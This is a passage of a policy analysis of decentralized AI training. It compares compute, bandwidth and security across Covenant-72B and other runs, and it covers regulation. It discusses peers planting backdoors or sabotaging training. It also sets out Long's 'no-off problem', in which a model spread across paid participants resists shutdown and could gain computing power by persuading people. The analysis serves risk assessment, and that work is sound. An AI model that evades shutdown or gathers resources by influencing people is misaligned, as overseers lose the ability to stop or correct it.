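Some people want open training to end a few companies' control over AI. For them, a trusted checker defeats the purpose. Whoever runs it can exclude participants, favour friends or change the model, and a government or a hacker could pressure that party. Covenant AI left Bittensor over a complaint of this kind.

Others mainly want to use computing power that would otherwise sit idle, or to let more people take part. For them, open computing under a trusted checker may be enough. BOINC's volunteers have worked this way for two decades, with each project's server deciding which results to accept. A trusted checker can run on much less hardware than training needs, so a university or a charity could afford to provide one.

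The checker's power depends on whether participants can verify its decisions and leave if they disagree. In Templar-1B, the updates were public and every peer computed the new weights itself, so long-standing peers could notice if the leading validator published different ones. Unfair rankings by the validator would be harder to prove, because individual loss scores are noisy. But each peer had a full copy of the model, so a dissatisfied group could have continued training without the validator.

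Splitting a model lets people with ordinary graphics cards take part, because each peer holds only one stage. But Pluralis wants to prevent anyone from assembling all the stages, so participants who lost confidence in the organiser would have no complete model to take with them. This gives whoever runs the trusted machines more power over the participants.

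## Is security what limits who can train capable models?

Covenant AI believes its 72-billion-parameter model has largely answered the question of whether security limits who can train capable models. Lidin and colleagues write that the training run shows open participation "is not only feasible, but can be achieved at unprecedented scale".

Security researchers are more cautious. Gorbunov and colleagues developed BTARD because one malicious peer can stop ordinary parallel training from converging. Dolatabadi and colleagues developed SENTINEL because, when a model is split across peers, a malicious peer running one of the middle sections can do similar damage. If security is the main barrier, few people would commit expensive hardware to a large run until somebody solves the problem, because a stranger could waste months of other people's work.

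The research group Epoch AI sees a different obstacle. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that training very large models over the internet is technically possible, but that the networks probably won't gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade.

### A thousandth of the largest known run

Researchers compare training runs by estimating the number of arithmetic operations as 6 × parameters × tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4.

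Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²². The table compares these runs with others and with two legal thresholds. The thresholds and the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), and the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

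| Run or threshold | Operations | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Node0 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1/300 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3/5 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10²⁶ | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI has estimated, but it dates from 2025. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the biggest runs of late 2026 are probably several times larger.

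Data centers are growing quickly too. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that a single site could do more than 20 such runs each month. At that rate, it could provide enough computing power to train another Covenant-72B about every 50 minutes.

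The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining methods become three times as efficient each year, so an open run of a fixed size should produce a better model every year. This is a reason to expect more capable open models, but not a smaller gap between them and the leading companies' models, because those companies benefit from the same improvements.

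### How large could an internet run become?

Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralized runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If decentralized runs and the leading companies' runs kept growing at their current rates, the decentralized runs would catch up after about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last so long, and uses two older networks to estimate how far it could go. The first is Folding@home, which peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as training GPT-4 took. The other is Bitcoin, whose equipment Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

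The Folding@home estimate is optimistic because it assumes that volunteers keep up a temporary peak for 100 days and that their machines are as fast at training as at simulating proteins. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn against translating the figure directly because the workloads are so different. The estimate also leaves out the loss from training on many machines that rarely synchronise. Epoch AI extrapolates elsewhere in its analysis that 10,000 peers using DiLoCo would need six times as many operations as a data center for the same result. With that penalty, the Folding@home run would be worth about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024.

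It makes more sense to compare Bitcoin mining with AI training by money than by electricity. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long of Pluralis notes that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. Long concludes that a network with the right incentives could gather far more computing power than any one company. But mining machines can't train models, and AI chips cost much more per watt. The $30 billion it takes to buy all of Bitcoin's equipment would buy only one gigawatt of AI computing.

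Even one gigawatt is far beyond what these projects can afford. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent decentralized training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, about half a percent of the $30 billion a gigawatt would cost. A network could grow without raising that money if its contributors bought the machines, as Bitcoin's miners did, but the contributors would need to expect a return.

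Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could continue for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold increase, the most Epoch AI considers possible, would take less than three years. The decentralized run would then have reached the Bitcoin-sized limit of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the leading companies' runs kept growing on their own trend, they would by then be about 15 times larger.

Epoch AI's estimate of the effective speed of Covenant AI's network seems too high. It puts the speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. But an average of 16.9 peers, each processing 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, works out to roughly 7 × 10¹⁶, which makes the network more than 4,000 times slower. The lower speed also fits better with Epoch AI's estimate that such networks could grow at least 30-fold, since Folding@home's peak was only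 2.7 times the higher speed.

There are few signs that the growth continued after Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Templar's old subnet had committed to a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. Nobody appears to have reported that the run took place, and the model the subnet produced that summer had 8.6 billion parameters. If a trillion-parameter model used all its weights for every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, training would take about three years at Covenant-72B's speed. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, describes a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines, but such a demonstration is much easier than completing a training run.

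### Does bandwidth still get in the way?

Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. If peers exchanged full gradients at every step, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. Recent runs use methods that have removed most of this obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that compressing INTELLECT-1's messages further would have allowed a model eight times larger. Because larger models also need more text, training it would take about 64 times as much computation. Sending updates in the background while training continues would allow the model size to double again.

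These methods reduce quality only slightly, at least in small groups. By Epoch AI's measure, INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of computing power. Epoch AI is therefore optimistic that bandwidth won't soon limit the size of training runs.

Covenant-72B seems to support this, since its peers spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange among 20 peers took 70 seconds, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. These figures are inconsistent, because each peer downloads up to 20 messages of about 2 gigabytes, which would take almost 11 minutes at that speed. The reported time is about right for 500 megabytes per second, so the peers may have had connections eight times faster than the paper states.

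Home connections are slower still. Rahman cites US averages of 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading one message and downloading 20 would take about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the 20 minutes of training between exchanges. Each peer downloads every other peer's message, so the download time grows with the number of peers and would reach almost three hours with 200 contributors. A different exchange method or longer rounds would help, but this design would not work well for a large number of home users, even if they all had suitable graphics cards.

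### Most of this computing power is still in data centers

Very few volunteers have the kind of server that a Covenant-72B peer needed. At Rahman's prices, the chips for a server with eight H100s cost $200,000, and H100s are older than the B200s used in that run. INTELLECT-1's servers were spread across up to eight data centers. Both runs show that people can train a model without putting all the hardware in one data center, but they provide little evidence about training on ordinary home computers.

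Node0 is better evidence of what home training can do, because it used mostly consumer graphics cards. Training it took about one three-hundredth as many operations as Covenant-72B, so Grok 4 took roughly 300,000 times as many as Node0.

The leading AI companies don't control a large share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, of which the largest data center has less than 2 percent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the total. But most of the other machines' owners bought them for their own work or to rent out. The organizers of an open run have to pay these owners or persuade them to give up the rent, and they can't compete on price with a company that uses the same chips more efficiently.

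### What vetted runs reveal about the security barrier

Security does not appear to be the main barrier. If it were, runs that admit only known participants should be much larger than open ones, because they avoid most of the problem. But INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which were both vetted, used less computing power than Covenant-72B, which was open. A group of universities or small companies that trusted each other could have trained a model 100 times larger without the defences in BTARD or SENTINEL. Nobody appears to have done so, which suggests that money and hardware are harder to find than trustworthy partners.

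Covenant-72B's experience supports this, since fewer peers took part than its team expected. Its filter did reject almost a third of the submissions. If the rejected submissions had all been useful, accepting them would have given the run about 1.4 times as much computing power. BOINC loses half its computing power to duplicated jobs. Both losses are substantial but small next to a thousandfold gap.

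The comparison works only if the defences succeed. If they fail, the loss could be much more than a factor of two, although after an obvious attack the organisers can return to a saved copy of the model and lose only the work since then. A backdoor is worse, because if somebody found one in the finished model, much of the training might be useless to anyone who needed a trustworthy model. Covenant-72B's rounds add up to about three months of training.

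Epoch AI's analysis makes a good case that computing power is scarce, but it leaves the security question open. It mentions trust and coordination as a challenge, then says that neither this nor the mixture of unreliable devices will ultimately stop large runs. The supporting footnote covers only unreliable devices, and its main example, SWARM, doesn't check whether a peer's numbers are right.

Security would probably matter more if open runs grew. A network like Folding@home, which had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak by Kryś and colleagues' count, would consist mainly of home machines. Most of these couldn't hold a large model, so the run would have to split it into stages, and it would have to admit far more people than any organiser could vet. Defences are weakest in these conditions, since SENTINEL needs trusted machines at both ends of the pipeline and an honest majority in every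 stage. A Bitcoin-like network of professional operators with large servers would avoid some of these problems, because each peer could hold more of the model and would have more to lose.

In a 2024 paper, Long considered the low speed of training a model split across machines the main obstacle, ahead of security. The paper lists five properties that large volunteer training needs: low communication, a model split across machines, freedom to join and leave, tolerance of malicious peers, and support for machines of different speeds. Long found that no system had all five, and progress on one often makes another worse. Node0 later came close to having four, but had almost no protection against malicious peers. Covenant-72B has a working filter against malicious peers, but every peer needs to hold the whole model.

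The evidence therefore suggests that computing power limits the size of today's runs. Security has more influence on who can take part and whether anyone should trust the result.

An open group can also avoid most of the cost by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Kryś and colleagues note that further training to improve a model's abilities suits decentralized networks particularly well because it needs less communication. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, although later tests they cite found it slightly worse than its starting model. It isn't clear whether decentralized training was the cause. If this approach improves, the total for pretraining will be a poor guide to what open networks can produce.

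### The no-off problem

A company can stop training or running a model by switching off its servers. Long argues that this becomes much harder when a model belongs to a network of paid participants. The model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts, so stopping it requires nearly all participants to withdraw within a short time. Long calls this the "no-off problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach Pluralis is developing.

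Payments make the problem worse. If the model earns money, participants who leave give up income, and newcomers have a reason to take their places. Long adds that a sufficiently persuasive model could gain more computing power by influencing people, even if it had no awareness or goals of its own.

Releasing a model's weights also makes it impossible to recall, but Kryś and colleagues argue that running a powerful open model for many users still takes specialised machines, usually in data centers, where a government can intervene. A network that ran the model on its participants' machines would remove that option. This is already possible on a small scale. Long cites Petals, a volunteer system built on Hivemind, which has run a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second.

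No large training run is this hard to stop yet. Covenant-72B depended on one leading validator, on commercial cloud storage and on a blockchain whose independence its own developers came to doubt. A court or government could have tried to interrupt the run by targeting any of these. But the participants had complete copies of the model and could have continued elsewhere, so an interruption might not have been permanent.

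Long nevertheless expects decentralized training to reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, arguing that it would spread power more widely and that public data and methods would protect users from hidden behaviour in the model. The argument about power is reasonable, but the one about hidden behaviour is much weaker, because the experiments described earlier showed that a single participant can plant a backdoor while everyone else follows the published method.

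### Do compute thresholds and chip controls reach open runs?

Most rules for advanced AI depend on how much computation is used to train a model. The EU requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 requires developers of models above 10²⁶ to publish information and report incidents. Covenant-72B is far below both thresholds. At its average speed, the network that trained it would need about four and a half years to reach the EU threshold. If the computation used in open runs had continued to grow 20-fold a year after March 2026, an open run would cross that threshold in spring 2027.

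Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models, argued that compute thresholds would probably be ineffective for any regulation that imposed real costs on developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade.

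Kryś and colleagues suggest separating distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation uses several sites, while in decentralized training, many contributors pool their machines without a central organiser. The distinction is useful because the two raise almost opposite problems for a regulator.

An organisation that wants to avoid the rules could secretly spread its own machines over many sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every current compute threshold this way, though it would cost much more than using a data centre. Rahman recommends registering chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. The simulations extrapolate far beyond any published experiment, so they are better evidence that the rules have this gap than of how capable the resulting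 model would be.

Such a developer has little use for the defences in this report, because it would be unlikely to invite strangers to join a secret run. An open run, by contrast, has to advertise for participants and publish its software, and Covenant-72B's participants could see each other's updates. Regulators could easily find such a run, but they might have trouble deciding who is responsible for it, especially if the contributors live in many countries and no company is in charge.

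Chip controls still affect open runs as long as these need expensive servers. Kryś and colleagues point out that better communication methods change how people can use chips but don't reduce the number they need, so export controls remain relevant. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that monitoring is fairly easy because a few companies own most of the advanced chips, and that cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power. Such monitoring should cover peers with eight B200s. It would not cover gaming cards in people's homes, but open runs have achieved the least with those.

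Special restrictions on open training would be hard to justify for now. The largest open run is a thousand times smaller than Grok 4, and many companies can train a better model privately. Kryś and colleagues likewise say that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind and society can build adequate defences. The case for intervention would be stronger if an open run approached the EU threshold without an identifiable organiser.

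*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers can divide training into pieces that suit consumer hardware, networks of small participants could train capable models without depending on a few companies. Kryś and colleagues add that people might contribute private data, such as recordings from their cars, that they would never give to an AI company. But keeping that data private would rule out recomputation as a defence.

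### Better defences can also remove a way to stop a run

Long points out that outsiders who consider a run dangerous could sabotage it if the network checks only some of the work and punishes cheats by taking their stake. They would join repeatedly, send bad gradients and accept the financial losses. Near-perfect checks with low overhead would make this impossible, and Long thinks physically disrupting the network might then be the only way left to stop such a run.

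This is a drawback, but poor security is an unreliable way to stop a dangerous training run. Sabotage works only during training, so it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and the participants can return to an earlier copy of the model. Anyone can use the same weakness, including competitors, vandals and people who want to plant a backdoor instead of stopping the run. A medical charity training a harmless model with volunteers would be just as exposed as a dangerous project, and probably less able to pay for repairs.

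The effect also depends on the defence. Vetting, SENTINEL and INTELLECT-2's trusted validators protect the model but leave someone in charge who can stop the run. BTARD aims to work without anyone in charge, so its success would do more to enable a run that nobody can stop. Splitting a model so that no participant can extract it would add to the problem, because the model would become more valuable to the network and outsiders would have no complete copy to examine.

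At the current scale, better defences probably do more good than harm. They protect volunteers and users from attacks that are possible today, while open runs still lack most of the computing power needed to train a model near the frontier. That judgement could change if open runs grew a hundredfold. Developers of larger systems could agree in advance on the conditions for pausing training and on who may do it, such as a majority of participants or a group of independent organisations. This power could also be abused, but everyone would at least know about it before contributing.

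### A larger open run would help settle the dispute

The best test would be an open run about 20 times the size of Covenant-72B, with some peers appointed to attack it. A run that large would be near the EU threshold, so the organisers should plan for safety evaluations and a way to stop it. The attackers should try both to disrupt training and to plant hidden backdoors, and the organisers should train a smaller vetted model with the same method for comparison.

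If the run attracted enough computing power and produced a good model despite the attacks, Covenant AI's confidence would be justified. If plenty of people offered machines but the organisers had to close membership or discard much of the work, security would be the main barrier. If too few suitable machines arrived, the attacks would hardly matter, and Epoch AI would be right about what limits these networks.

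Such a run would be expensive, but existing projects could provide useful evidence now by publishing how much computing power they lost to slow connections, honest faults, deliberate attacks and mistaken rejections, and how many potential contributors left because they lacked the hardware. Covenant-72B's report includes some of this information, but it doesn't separate malicious submissions from faulty ones.
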